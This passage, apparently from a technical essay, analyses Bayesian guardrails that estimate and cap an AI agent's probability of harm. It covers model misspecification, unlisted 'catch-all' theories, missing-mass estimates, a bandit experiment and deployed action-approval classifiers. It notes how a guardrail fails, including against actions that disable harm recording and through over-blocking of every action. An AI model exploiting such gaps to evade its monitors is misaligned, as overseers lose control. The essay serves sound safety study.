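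The relative entropy from the truth is about 0.004 for the staging-only hypothesis and 1.74 for the shared-volume hypothesis, so the posterior converges on staging only. After one record with the entry, the maximum rule with α = 0.005 still blocks the deletion. A second such record lowers the shared-volume hypothesis's posterior from 0.01 to about 0.0009, so the rule excludes it and the bound falls from 0.5 to 0. The guardrail then approves an action with a 90% chance of causing harm, and more records move the posterior further toward the staging-only hypothesis.

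Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that the data can't distinguish. One predicts when harm occurs, and the other predicts when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, they make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors doesn't change. If both are on the list and α is low enough, the maximum rule uses whichever is more pessimistic. If only the theory about recorded harm is on the list, it fits the data perfectly, with zero relative entropy from the truth, but is wrong about any action that disables the recording.

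Rare harms pose a similar problem. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider a statistician who fits bell curves to data that don't follow one. With enough data, the posterior settles on the bell curve with the correct mean and standard deviation. That curve puts the probability of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean at about two in a billion. The true probability could be as high as one in 36, about 14 million times greater. Owhadi and colleagues call this comparison "almost perversely extreme", because even a moderate sample from such a distribution would obviously not look like a bell curve. Their more realistic worry is a distribution that looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails, which is mostly where the disasters a guardrail is meant to prevent would lie. Ordinary amounts of data may not reveal the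 difference.

Even convergence on the nearest theory is not assured. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples showing that it needs extra assumptions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a classification problem in which most of the posterior weight stays on bad models forever, although the bad model with the most weight keeps changing. How much this matters depends on the quantity of interest. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), the effect of a false model can range "from non-existent to profound", and finding out how large it is requires non-Bayesian checks.

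One possible repair is to widen each theory. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) replaces each theory's prediction with the worst prediction of any distribution within a chosen relative entropy of that theory. If the truth lies within that distance of the theory the posterior settles on, the estimate is not too low in the long run. But the designers have to choose the distance, and in the deletion example no finite distance is enough. The staging-only hypothesis gives harm a probability of exactly 0, so any distribution that gives harm a positive probability is infinitely far from it. If the hypothesis gave harm a probability of 0.001 instead, a distance of 0.01 would raise the estimate to about 0.008. Reaching the true figure of 0.9 would take a distance of about 5.9. That is more than three times the distance between the truth and the shared-volume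 hypothesis, which the data had quickly ruled out.

### Can the list be broad enough to include everything?

Another response is to include so many theories that the truth is bound to be among them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, suggest using every world-model that a computer program can describe, in a technical sense. They consider it innocuous to assume that a class this large contains the true model, an assumption called realizability. They acknowledge that the calculations become intractable.

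The agent collects world-models in order of probability until they cover a fraction β of the posterior, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. The safety proof uses the fact that, for any event that has never happened and is simple enough to compute, the class of world-models contains a twin of the true one. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever, so no data from before the event can count against it. If β is high enough for the twin to stay among the models considered, the agent either avoids causing the event or hands the decision to a human mentor.

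This is the closest these theorems come to protecting against unknown dangers. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, because some twin assigns it the worst outcome. The worst-case assignment has the same advantage. However, the twin copies the true world-model, so the proof still requires the true world-model to be in the class. β may also have to be very close to 1. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the truth's prior and c is the twin's prior as a fraction of w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this below 5% requires a β of at least 0.9999995. Harmless events have twins too, so an agent this cautious avoids novelty in general.

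A broad list also makes each prior small. One standard prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit in the program that describes it. A true theory that takes 1,000 bits then has a prior of roughly 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be lower still. Cohen and colleagues note that an initial period of supervised operation can help, because the posterior at the end of it serves as the new prior. This period can raise the true theory's share enormously if its rivals make different predictions during that time, but it does little against rivals that differ from the truth only about actions nobody has taken yet. Cohen and colleagues also consider realizability infeasible in many real settings, because a computational model of a demonstrator will never match the real one exactly.

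In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues also rely on a broad class of models. They require the class to contain at least one correct causal model, and they defend this requirement by allowing models of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code. Every known scientific model should fit into such a class. But a theory can be in the class without affecting any estimate, because no computer can average over all these models. In this design, a trained component proposes a small set of relevant explanations, and the predictor can average over those. If that component never proposes the scheduled job as an explanation, and the network hasn't learned about such jobs in some other way, the guardrail works no better than if the class had excluded that explanation.

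*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) avoids this difficulty by assuming an oracle that computes the posterior and the harm probabilities. In comments accompanying the paper, a co-author agrees with the likely objection that obtaining the oracle is the hard part.

The safety guarantee in the 2026 paper is relative to the Bayesian posterior. Its main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, defined as one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the odds of harm too much, as measured by the posterior. Suppose the posterior gives almost no weight to the scheduled job. A predictor that rates the deletion as safe then agrees with the posterior, so it doesn't count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

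The paper also assumes that the exact posterior, used behind the guardrail, would keep the total added risk acceptable over a whole deployment. This assumption would remain even with unlimited computing power. The guardrail's trigger rule checks one release at a time, and many individually acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk. The theorem addresses a different danger, a predictor that departs from the honest posterior in a coordinated way, and it can't replace an allowance for unmodelled hazards.

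### Adding the catch-all to the plausible set

If listing every theory is impractical, the designers could add the catch-all to the list as one more theory, with a harm probability of 1. This extension combines Bengio and colleagues' maximum rule with the worst-case assignment. They don't propose it, and their theorems don't cover it.

For the three theories about the second volume, we use α = 0.05. To add a catch-all with posterior ε, we multiply the three theories' posteriors by 1 − ε.

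| | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.576 | 0.564 |
| Old logs | 0.288 | 0.282 |
| Current bookings | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| Catch-all | 0.04, excluded | 0.06, included |
| Highest harm probability in the set | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average with r = 1 | 0.061 | 0.081 |

The catch-all ranks last, so the posteriors of all theories up to and including it sum to 1, and it enters the set when ε reaches α. At ε = 0.04 it is still outside the set, so the bound stays at 0.2. Raising ε to 0.06 brings it into the set and raises the bound to 1, but the average rises by only about 0.02.

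The jump affects every action, because the catch-all assigns a harm probability of 1 to anything the agent proposes. Under the maximum rule, if the catch-all is in the set, the guardrail blocks everything, including reading a file. If it is out, the guardrail behaves as though no theories were missing from the list. Under the averaging rule, actions can still pass if ε is well below the approval threshold.

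The extension also doesn't restore the guarantee for unlisted theories. A bound of 1 is always correct, so the designers would only need an assurance that the catch-all will be in the set whenever the truth is unlisted. The supermartingale argument can provide one only if the catch-all assigns definite probabilities to the data. Suppose the designers define it as a weighted mixture of unlisted theories with a total prior of 0.06, and the truth has a thousandth of that weight. The truth's prior is then 0.00006. With 95% probability, its posterior, and therefore the catch-all's, stays at or above 0.000003. To be sure of including the catch-all at that level, α would have to be about 0.000003 or less, and the guardrail would then block every action even if the evidence for the listed theories were very strong. Designers who could write down such a mixture would also have already modelled the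 theories in it. If they can't write it down, the catch-all assigns no definite probability to the data, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

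## Can the size of the unexplained probability be measured?

A guardrail can estimate part of ε from its own calculations. The rest depends on records of past surprises and on human judgement.

Few guardrails could average over every theory their software can express. A practical one would average over theories drawn by a sampler, a program that picks theories at random, ideally with probabilities equal to their posteriors. ε then has two parts: the probability of theories that the software can express but the sampler never drew, and the probability of theories that the software can't express. For example, if the guardrail describes a database as a fixed network of connections, with no way to represent time, its sampler will never draw the scheduled-job theory from the deletion example, however long it runs.

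Let k be the probability that no expressible theory is true, and let s be the share of the remaining probability that the sampler missed. Then

ε = k + (1 − k)·s

If k and s are both 0.003, ε is about 0.006, which was enough to block the deletion under the worst-case assignment.

Designers can shrink k by giving the software a richer language. At the extreme, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues for Ray Solomonoff's prior, which covers every computable theory. But 10,000 draws would reach very little of that class, so s would grow.

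### Counting the theories drawn only once

In statistics, the missing mass is the total probability of everything a sample has missed. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), estimating it dates back to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of values that appear exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If 30 theories appear exactly once in 10,000 draws, the estimate of s is 0.003.

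This works because a draw's theory is missing from the other 9,999 draws only if that theory was drawn exactly once. So 30 of the 10,000 draws would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, which suggests that the next draw has about a 0.3% chance of being new.

A theory with posterior p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of never appearing in n draws, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all theories. The estimate is the number of theories that appear once, divided by n, and its expected value is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n, or 0.0001 here. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) points out that this bias does not show up in a simpler model that treats the number of draws as random.

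Chance errors matter more. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error for the least favourable distribution is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, where n is the number of draws. With 10,000 draws, the typical error for that distribution is about 0.008, more than twice the estimate itself. The error is usually far smaller when few theories appear only once, because a count of 30 would vary by only five or six from run to run. But designers who want a guarantee for every possible posterior need many more draws. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a theorem that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most e^(−t²n). With 10,000 draws and a 5% risk, t is about 0.017, which is larger than the approval threshold of 0.01. Reducing t to 0.001 takes about three million draws, and the estimate's own error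 must still be added to t.

The count takes almost no computation once the draws exist, so a guardrail could update it continuously. An algorithm in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) does this to choose which of several sources to query next. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) cites a use closer to a guardrail's, in which the same statistics measure how far a simulation of a biological molecule has converged.

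The method needs independent draws and a rule for deciding when two draws are the same theory. Many samplers move from one theory to a similar one and may stay on each for several steps. If a sampler stays on every theory for 20 steps, nothing appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, even if the sampler has missed most of the posterior. If theories are written in ordinary language and every wording counts as a new theory, every draw is unique and the estimate is 1.

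### Regions the sampler never reaches

Good–Turing estimates the chance that a given sampler will produce something new. That chance equals the unsampled share of the posterior only if the sampler draws from the whole posterior.

Suppose 20% of the posterior belongs to a group of theories in which the live system depends on the volume through a backup tool and a shared login. The two features fit the data well together but badly on their own, so a sampler that starts from a staging-only theory and changes one feature at a time may never reach this group. Its draws can still include 30 theories that appear once, which gives an estimate of 0.003 for the unexplained probability when the true value is about 0.202. A longer run makes the error worse, because the sampler keeps revisiting the theories it can reach and fewer of them appear only once. The estimate falls towards zero while the true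 value stays above 0.2.

Designers could estimate s, the share of the posterior that the sampler missed, if they had an independent estimate of the normalising constant, Z. Z is the sum, over all expressible theories, of each theory's prior multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. Samplers usually don't calculate Z because they need only ratios of these products. If designers can estimate Z another way, they can add up the products for the distinct theories the sampler found, call the total F, and estimate s as 1 − F/Z. For example, if F is four in a million and Z is five in a million, the sampler has missed 20% of the posterior.

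However, the estimate of Z can miss the same theories that F leaves out. One simple method draws theories from the prior and averages the probabilities they give to the data. Suppose the missing theories have a combined prior of one in a million, predict the data with certainty, and account for the whole difference between F and Z. A sample of 10,000 theories from the prior has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. If it includes none, the estimate of Z will be close to F, and no theories will seem to be missing.

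Designers can also run the sampler from several starting points. If the runs settle on different groups of theories, at least one run has missed something. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is missing. If a group attracts one start in ten, 20 runs will all miss it about 12% of the time, and if it attracts one start in a thousand, they will all miss it 98% of the time. Designers can use Good–Turing here too. If two of the 20 runs end in groups that no other run reached, another run has about a 10% chance of finding a new group. That chance is only weak evidence about the new group's posterior, but once a run finds a group, the guardrail can add its products to F and compare it directly with the others.

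### The likelihood of "none of the above"

None of these methods can estimate k, because the sampler can never draw a theory that the software can't express. To isolate this problem, we assume from here on that the sampler has found every expressible theory that matters, so s is zero and ε equals k. The designers could then calculate ε with Bayes' rule if they could supply the catch-all's prior and x, the probability of the data if the catch-all is true.

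Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, calls x "totally intractable". Some undiscovered theories in the catch-all entail the data, but this implies nothing about the catch-all as a whole. Salmon argues that we would have to guess the future history of science to work out x. He instead compares only the ratios of known theories' posteriors, because x cancels out of them. This doesn't work for a guardrail, which needs absolute probabilities.

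The prior is no easier to measure. Abner Shimony, who named the catch-all, suggested giving it no numerical prior, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree. John Earman described each new theory as drawing its prior from the catch-all, and worried that later theories would receive less and less. Suppose a guardrail's catch-all starts with a prior of 0.01, and each newly discovered explanation takes half of what is left. After five discoveries, the catch-all has about 0.0003. The guardrail now assigns a higher probability to its list being complete, although five surprises should probably have lowered that probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the prior indefinite, but they accept that Earman's worry returns once someone fixes a value, which a guardrail's designers have to do.

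### Assuming the worst about the data as well as the harm

A cautious designer might respond to Salmon by setting both x and r to their worst values, with x = 1. In the deletion example, this raised ε from 0.01 to 0.13 after 20 records. The problem is general and most striking when the modelled hypotheses predict well.

Suppose the guardrail has seen 100 yes-or-no observations, and every modelled hypothesis gave a probability of 0.9 to each outcome that occurred. The probability of the whole sequence under these hypotheses is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0000266. If the catch-all has a prior of 0.01 and x is 1, then

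ε = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0000266) ≈ 0.997

With r = 1, the estimated probability of harm is at least 0.997 for every action, so the guardrail blocks them all, even though its hypotheses favoured the right outcome all 100 times.

Each observation multiplies the odds in favour of the modelled hypotheses by 0.9, so ε passes a threshold of 0.01 at the first observation and one half at the 44th. A smaller prior only delays this. If the catch-all starts at one in a million, ε passes 0.01 at the 88th observation. With the original prior, the result is even more extreme if the modelled hypotheses are perfectly calibrated, so that 90 outcomes go the way they favoured and 10 go the other way. The exact sequence is then so improbable under the modelled hypotheses that they keep less than a trillionth of the posterior.

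The mistake is to set x to 1 whatever the data are. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a theory's probabilities for them must sum to 1, so no theory can predict more than one of them with certainty. For any sequence, some theory predicts it with certainty, but the designers can identify that theory only after seeing the data. If they divided the catch-all's prior equally among 2¹⁰⁰ theories, one for each sequence, x would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε would fall to about 3 × 10⁻²⁸.

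The table shows what happens between these extremes. It assumes that the catch-all gives the same probability to each outcome that occurred.

| Probability the catch-all gives to each outcome | ε after 10 observations | ε after 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 0.85 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.91 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| 0.95 | 0.017 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.997 |

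After 100 observations, ε can be almost anything, depending on the probability that unlisted theories assign to each observation, which nobody knows. Raising that probability from 0.9 to 0.91 triples ε. A guardrail that never updates ε from its prior is using the row for 0.9, which assumes that unlisted theories predict routine data about as well as listed ones. This assumption is plausible for dangers like the scheduled job, which looks much like the staging-only hypothesis until someone deletes the volume.

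Designers have a principled reason to be pessimistic about harm but not about the data. A single theory can imply that every action does harm without contradicting itself, but it would contradict itself if it predicted every possible data sequence with certainty. Applying maxmin expected utility to a set of theories can avoid this contradiction, because the set can contain a different theory for each sequence. However, the guardrail would still block every action, and collecting more data would only make the block harder to lift.

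### Estimates from past surprises

Designers don't need x if they know how often lists like theirs have turned out to be incomplete. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that past scientists often failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories that the evidence supported equally well, so present scientists probably do too. Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, prefers a version of this argument that doesn't rely on induction. If we are confident in a theory only because it beats its known rivals, we still need a reason to think there are no serious unknown ones.

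Rowbottom imagines archaeologists in 1850 who find what look like drawings of ducks throughout the ruins of an Iberian civilisation. Then someone digs up the remains of a previously unknown animal, the rabbit, and the drawings fit it just as well. A guardrail could be in the same position if its configuration record lists a volume as "staging" only because nobody renamed the volume after it went live.

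Ruhmkorff (2011) discusses the main criticism of Stanford in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, which is that science as a whole can think of an alternative even when individual scientists don't. This reply works well for physics but less well for a guardrail, because a guardrail has one list and must decide now, while a scientific community can wait for someone to think of the missing theory. The reply helps more if many independent teams have contributed to the list. Dellsén develops another reply from the idea that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence. By that reasoning, a long and varied search that turns up no new explanations is some reason to lower ε.

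*Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin 2012, published in a journal in 2013) proves that, in a standard logic of belief, a player in a game can never believe that there is something she is unaware of, because she considers only the possibilities she is aware of. But she can have inductive support for that claim. Grant and Quiggin define past experience as supporting a claim if she believes that it was true at some earlier time and doesn't believe that it was ever false. Anyone who has discovered an overlooked possibility meets this condition for the claim "there are possibilities I am unaware of". Other people's unawareness can provide similar support.

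Grant and Quiggin suggest that people may reasonably rule out actions if induction supports the claim that those actions will have unforeseen consequences. Induction either supports the claim or does not, so one surprise counts as much as fifty. Grant and Quiggin warn that this reasoning could be paralysing if taken to an extreme. They also allow that someone who has handled a limited kind of problem without surprises may treat their list of possibilities as complete for that kind of problem.

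An audit can estimate ε. Suppose engineers review 2,000 past deletions and find 12 in which the true explanation was missing from the guardrail's list. The estimate is 0.006, and it requires neither a prior for the catch-all nor a value for x. But its standard error is about 0.0017, too large to distinguish 0.006 from 0.004, and those two values led to opposite verdicts in the deletion example. Reducing the standard error to about 0.0005 takes around 20,000 reviews. If an audit of 300 deletions finds no missing explanations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is still almost 1%.

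Good–Turing can also help if the engineers record the mechanism behind each deletion's effects. If 30 mechanisms occur exactly once in 10,000 deletions, the next deletion has about a 0.3% chance of involving a mechanism that the audit never found. Real deletions, unlike the sampler's draws, can involve mechanisms that the software can't express.

Audits tend to miss harmless surprises because engineers tend to investigate when something breaks. This makes the estimate of ε too low and any estimate of r too high. The estimates also apply only if the audited deletions resemble the proposed one, and an agent's choices may differ from those of human engineers. Surprises may be more common for some kinds of action than for others.

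### Reading the number from bets

If there are no useful records, designers can ask experts. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) shows how to infer a person's probability for the unknown from their choices. In its example, a patient chooses between two medicines, each of which can succeed, fail or have an effect nobody has described. That gives nine combinations, four of which involve only known outcomes. If the patient's preferences satisfy the paper's axioms, they determine a unique probability for each combination and a separate utility for the unknown outcome, which reflects whether the patient fears it or finds it exciting.

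For a guardrail, the same method could use a bet that pays $100 unless a later investigation finds an explanation that was not on the list. If an engineer is indifferent between this bet and a lottery ticket with a 99.4% chance of winning $100, the engineer's ε is 0.006. Karni and Vierø require that every bet can be settled, so this works only if someone will eventually find out what happened. The method also keeps utility separate, so an engineer who is frightened of unknown explanations should express that through r or the approval threshold, not through a larger ε.

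Their model also avoids the problem with Earman's well. After a discovery, the relative probabilities of the combinations that were already fully described stay the same, but the total probability of the unknown can shrink, grow or stay constant. Explorers who mapped a new region of the Earth had less left to find, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure opened up new questions. Finding one undocumented scheduled job could reduce the probability of the unknown if it looks like an isolated oversight, or increase it if it looks like a sign that nobody documents such jobs. The model allows for both but can't be used to determine which is right, because it measures people's beliefs and not whether they are accurate. Dominitz and Manski use degrees of membership instead of probabilities partly because people may feel unable to form credible probabilities, but they also leave the choice of those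 degrees to the decision maker's judgement.

### What a guardrail could compute at run time

A guardrail could compute the Good–Turing estimate of s during operation and, if time allows, compare runs from several starting points. Estimates of Z are better suited to tests before deployment. People have to set k, and they can revise it after each audit.

The guardrail can also check whether its hypotheses fit the data at all. If they give a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 predictions, about 90 should come true, with a standard deviation of 3. If only 70 do, something is probably missing from the list, as the food inspector suspected after five positive tests. The guardrail could then stop and ask a person, but it couldn't calculate how much to raise ε, because that depends on x. A good fit is not very reassuring, since the scheduled job would hardly affect routine predictions.

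More computing power can reduce s but not k. In the deletion example, suppose k is 0.003 and extra draws reduce s from 0.003 to 0.001. If h(a) stays at 0.005, U(a) falls from about 0.0110 to 0.0090, and the guardrail approves the deletion. If the designers had set k at 0.006, the guardrail would have blocked the deletion however long the sampler ran.

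## When does the rule block every action, and what do experiments show about its cost?

If ε is the same for every action, the worst-case assignment works like a stricter approval threshold. How close the guardrail comes to blocking every action depends on the gap between C and ε.

### The rule as a lower threshold

With r = 1, the guardrail approves an action when (1 − ε)·h(a) + ε ≤ C. Subtracting ε from both sides and dividing by 1 − ε gives

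h(a) ≤ (C − ε)/(1 − ε)

The right-hand side is the same for every action, so it acts as a new threshold on h(a). The ranking of actions does not change, because U(a) rises whenever h(a) does. For C = 0.01, the new threshold depends on ε as follows.

| ε | Highest h(a) that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 |
| 0.004 | 0.0060 |
| 0.006 | 0.0040 |
| 0.009 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | 0 |
| above 0.01 | nothing passes |

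In the last row the new threshold is negative, and no probability can be that low, so the rule also blocks any safer alternative the agent tries next. For other values of r, the threshold is (C − ε·r)/(1 − ε), and the rule blocks every action once ε·r exceeds C. If r is one in three, this happens when ε exceeds 0.03.

A lower threshold is a poor defence against dangers outside the model. Suppose an agent proposes two deletions. The first is harmless, but the volume's configuration record is ambiguous, so h(a) is 0.005. The second would trigger the scheduled job that nobody modelled and erase live records, but all the evidence suggests that it affects only staging, so h(a) is 0.0001. With ε = 0.006, U(a) is about 0.0110 for the first deletion and 0.0061 for the second. The guardrail blocks the harmless deletion and approves the dangerous one. To block the second, the designers would have to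 raise ε above about 0.0099, and the guardrail would then block every other action with h(a) of 0.0001 or more.

The rule helps if unmodelled dangers tend to accompany modelled ones. For example, an ambiguous record may indicate a badly documented system, where undocumented jobs are more common. Designers can test this on past actions. With ε = 0.006, the rule changes the verdict only for actions with an h(a) between about 0.004 and 0.01. Suppose 10,000 past actions fall in that range. If 50 of them did harm, the rate is 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold, so blocking them would have been a mistake. If 200 did harm, the rate is 2%, and blocking them would have been right. Designers need to collect these records before they switch the rule on, because they can't observe what blocked actions would have done.

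The greater the possible harm, the smaller the ε at which the rule blocks every action. If the harm is 10,000 times as bad as completing the action is good, C is 0.0001, and any larger ε blocks everything. To show with 95% confidence that explanations are missing for at most 0.0001 of actions, an audit would have to check about 30,000 actions and find no missing explanations. Blocking everything may be reasonable if designers believe that unlisted explanations are this likely and nearly always lead to harm. But in that case they shouldn't run the agent at all, and they can decide that once, without a guardrail that checks each action.

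### Charging ε to many actions

A guardrail that checks actions one at a time adds ε to the estimated chance of harm from each action. To estimate the chance of harm over a whole task, the designers have to decide how to combine these ε terms.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and an agent takes 100 actions, none of which has any modelled risk. If each action has its own independent chance of meeting an unlisted danger, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. This might fairly describe 100 deletions at 100 unrelated companies. If all the deletions are on one system, the catch-all may be a single fact about the world, such as whether an undocumented job copies deletions to the live database. If so, that fact is the same for every action, and the catch-all adds at most 0.001 in total, however many actions the agent takes.

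Many cases lie in between. For an agent that takes ten actions on each of ten unrelated databases, the total is about 0.01. Over 5,000 actions, the total is 0.993 if the risks are independent, but no more than 0.001 if they all depend on a single fact. Choosing between these two readings can therefore matter far more than choosing between r = 0.1 and r = 1.

Whether ε is counted for every action or once for the whole task also affects when the guardrail starts blocking everything. Suppose the designers allow a 1% chance of harm for a 100-action task and divide it evenly, so each action is allowed about 0.0001. If the guardrail adds an ε of 0.001 to every action's estimated chance of harm, it blocks them all. If it counts 0.001 once for the whole task, 0.009 remains for modelled harm, or 0.00009 per action, which is only slightly stricter than having no ε.

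The single charge can hide how bad the outcome would be. With r = 1, the expected number of harmful actions is 0.1 whether the dangers are independent or all depend on a single fact. Independent dangers would usually do harm one at a time, whereas a single fact has a one in 1,000 chance of making all 100 actions harmful. The later deletions add little harm if they all affect the same live database. But if each could destroy a different customer's records, a single charge of 0.001 understates the possible harm, and the designers need to consider how many harms could occur as well as whether any would.

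One harmless action does not rule out unlisted dangers, because the hidden job might run only at the end of the month or only on large volumes. But if r = 1 is taken as a literal prediction, with the catch-all a single fact that makes every action harmful, Bayes' rule would cut ε to zero after the first harmless action. The guardrail would then stop allowing for unlisted dangers. If r = 1 is only an upper limit on an unknown rate, a harmless action does not determine how far ε should fall.

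### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails in a simulated bandit problem, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown rewards. There are ten arms, and each has or lacks each of ten features. A random draw at the start of each episode determines which features are rewarded. The agent can see each arm's features but doesn't know which ones are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

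If the reward from a pull exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. An arm whose average equals the limit causes an explosion on half of its pulls, and an arm whose average is two points lower causes one on about 2% of them. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

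Each of the 1,024 possible patterns is a theory. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all of them and updates these after every pull. It picks arms at random, favoring those it expects to give more reward. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail blocks all ten arms. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes, for several values of the approval threshold C.

The experiment compared four guardrails, each of which blocks an arm if its estimate of harm exceeds C:

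- The "cheating" guardrail uses the harm probability under the true pattern, which no real guardrail would know.
- The posterior predictive guardrail uses the average over all patterns, h(a).
- The maximum rule uses the highest harm probability given by any pattern that passes the plausibility cutoff α.
- The fourth guardrail finds the pattern with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and uses that pattern's harm probability. It comes from the theorem for independent observations, although the observations here are not independent.

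The cheating guardrail allowed almost no deaths (explosions) when C was small, but many when C was 0.1. Even perfect knowledge of each action's risk doesn't keep the total risk low if the agent acts often enough. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions, each with a 0.1 probability of harm, would end about 93% of episodes in an explosion. The posterior predictive guardrail also had no deaths at small values of C but many at larger ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

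The results for the maximum rule depended heavily on α. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 explosions came so early that the agent lost the chance to earn more. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, even at larger values of C, because the highest estimate tended to be well above the true harm probability. Both deaths and rewards were therefore low. Intermediate values of α did about as well as the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The fourth guardrail was about as restrictive as the maximum rule with a low α.

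The starting probabilities help explain why a low α hurts the agent's performance so much. All 1,024 patterns begin with the same probability, so the cutoff admits at most 1/α patterns. That is ten when α = 0.1 and all of them when α is below 1/1,024, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. A typical arm has five features, so its average reward under that pattern would be 5. The explosion limit is about 4, so the guardrail blocks the arm at any C below one half. The agent can't pull a blocked arm to find out whether it is safe, and if the guardrail blocks all ten arms at the start, the episode ends before the agent learns anything.

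Unfortunately, the theorem requires a very low α. The true pattern's prior is only 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the maximum rule's estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. For this test, the agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no blocking and no deaths. At larger values of α, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A guardrail can therefore have a good overall record and still underestimate the harm probability of the actions it most needs to block.

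In every episode, the true pattern was one of the 1,024 theories, so the correct value of ε was zero. The experiment therefore measures the downside of pessimism over known theories and does not test unexplained probability. Under the threshold formula, a posterior predictive guardrail with C = 0.1, a constant ε = 0.05 and r = 1 would make the same decisions in this game as one with no ε and C set to about 0.053. Testing whether ε protects against a missing theory would require rewards that no listed pattern can produce, such as two features that give a reward only in combination.

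### How often do working guardrails block harmless actions?

The error rates of existing guardrails for language-model agents show how many harmless actions a check can block in practice, and some experiments show what happens when a check becomes more cautious. But these guardrails don't calculate ε, so their error rates don't measure how many actions the worst-case assignment would block or how much harm it would prevent.

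Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, observed total blocking directly. For each of 360 software issues, they took one proposed patch that had passed its tests and one that had failed. Four AI reviewers estimated the probability that each patch would fail, and a second model gave its own estimate. Ordinary code then combined the two numbers and compared the result with a threshold. When a wrong approval and a wrong rejection counted as equally bad, the threshold was 0.5, and the system accepted 58% to 68% of the patches, depending on the reviewer. When a wrong approval counted as ten times as bad, the threshold fell to 1/11, and the system accepted none. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 and setting r = 1 with ε = 0.45 would have had exactly the same effect.

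The estimates were useful at the first threshold, but none was low enough to pass the second. Half the patches were faulty by design, so a system that reviews mostly sound patches might not have this problem as early.

The same experiment shows the danger of building caution into the estimate. In another version, Kudum and colleagues told the reviewers about the tenfold penalty for wrong approvals and asked for a probability and a decision together. The reported probabilities changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although the evidence was the same. Three of the four reviewers reported lower average risks when wrong approvals were penalized more heavily. All four made worse decisions than if they had rejected every patch. A designer who wants to assume the worst should therefore add ε in code rather than try to raise h(a) by telling a model to be pessimistic.

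#### Error rates of deployed classifiers

Two companies have published error rates for classifiers that approve their programming agents' actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second reasons at more length about whatever the first flags. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

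OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar check for actions that reach outside its sandbox, an isolated workspace. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) measured how often the check accepted actions that users at OpenAI had approved. They used synthetic cases to test how well it caught dangerous actions.

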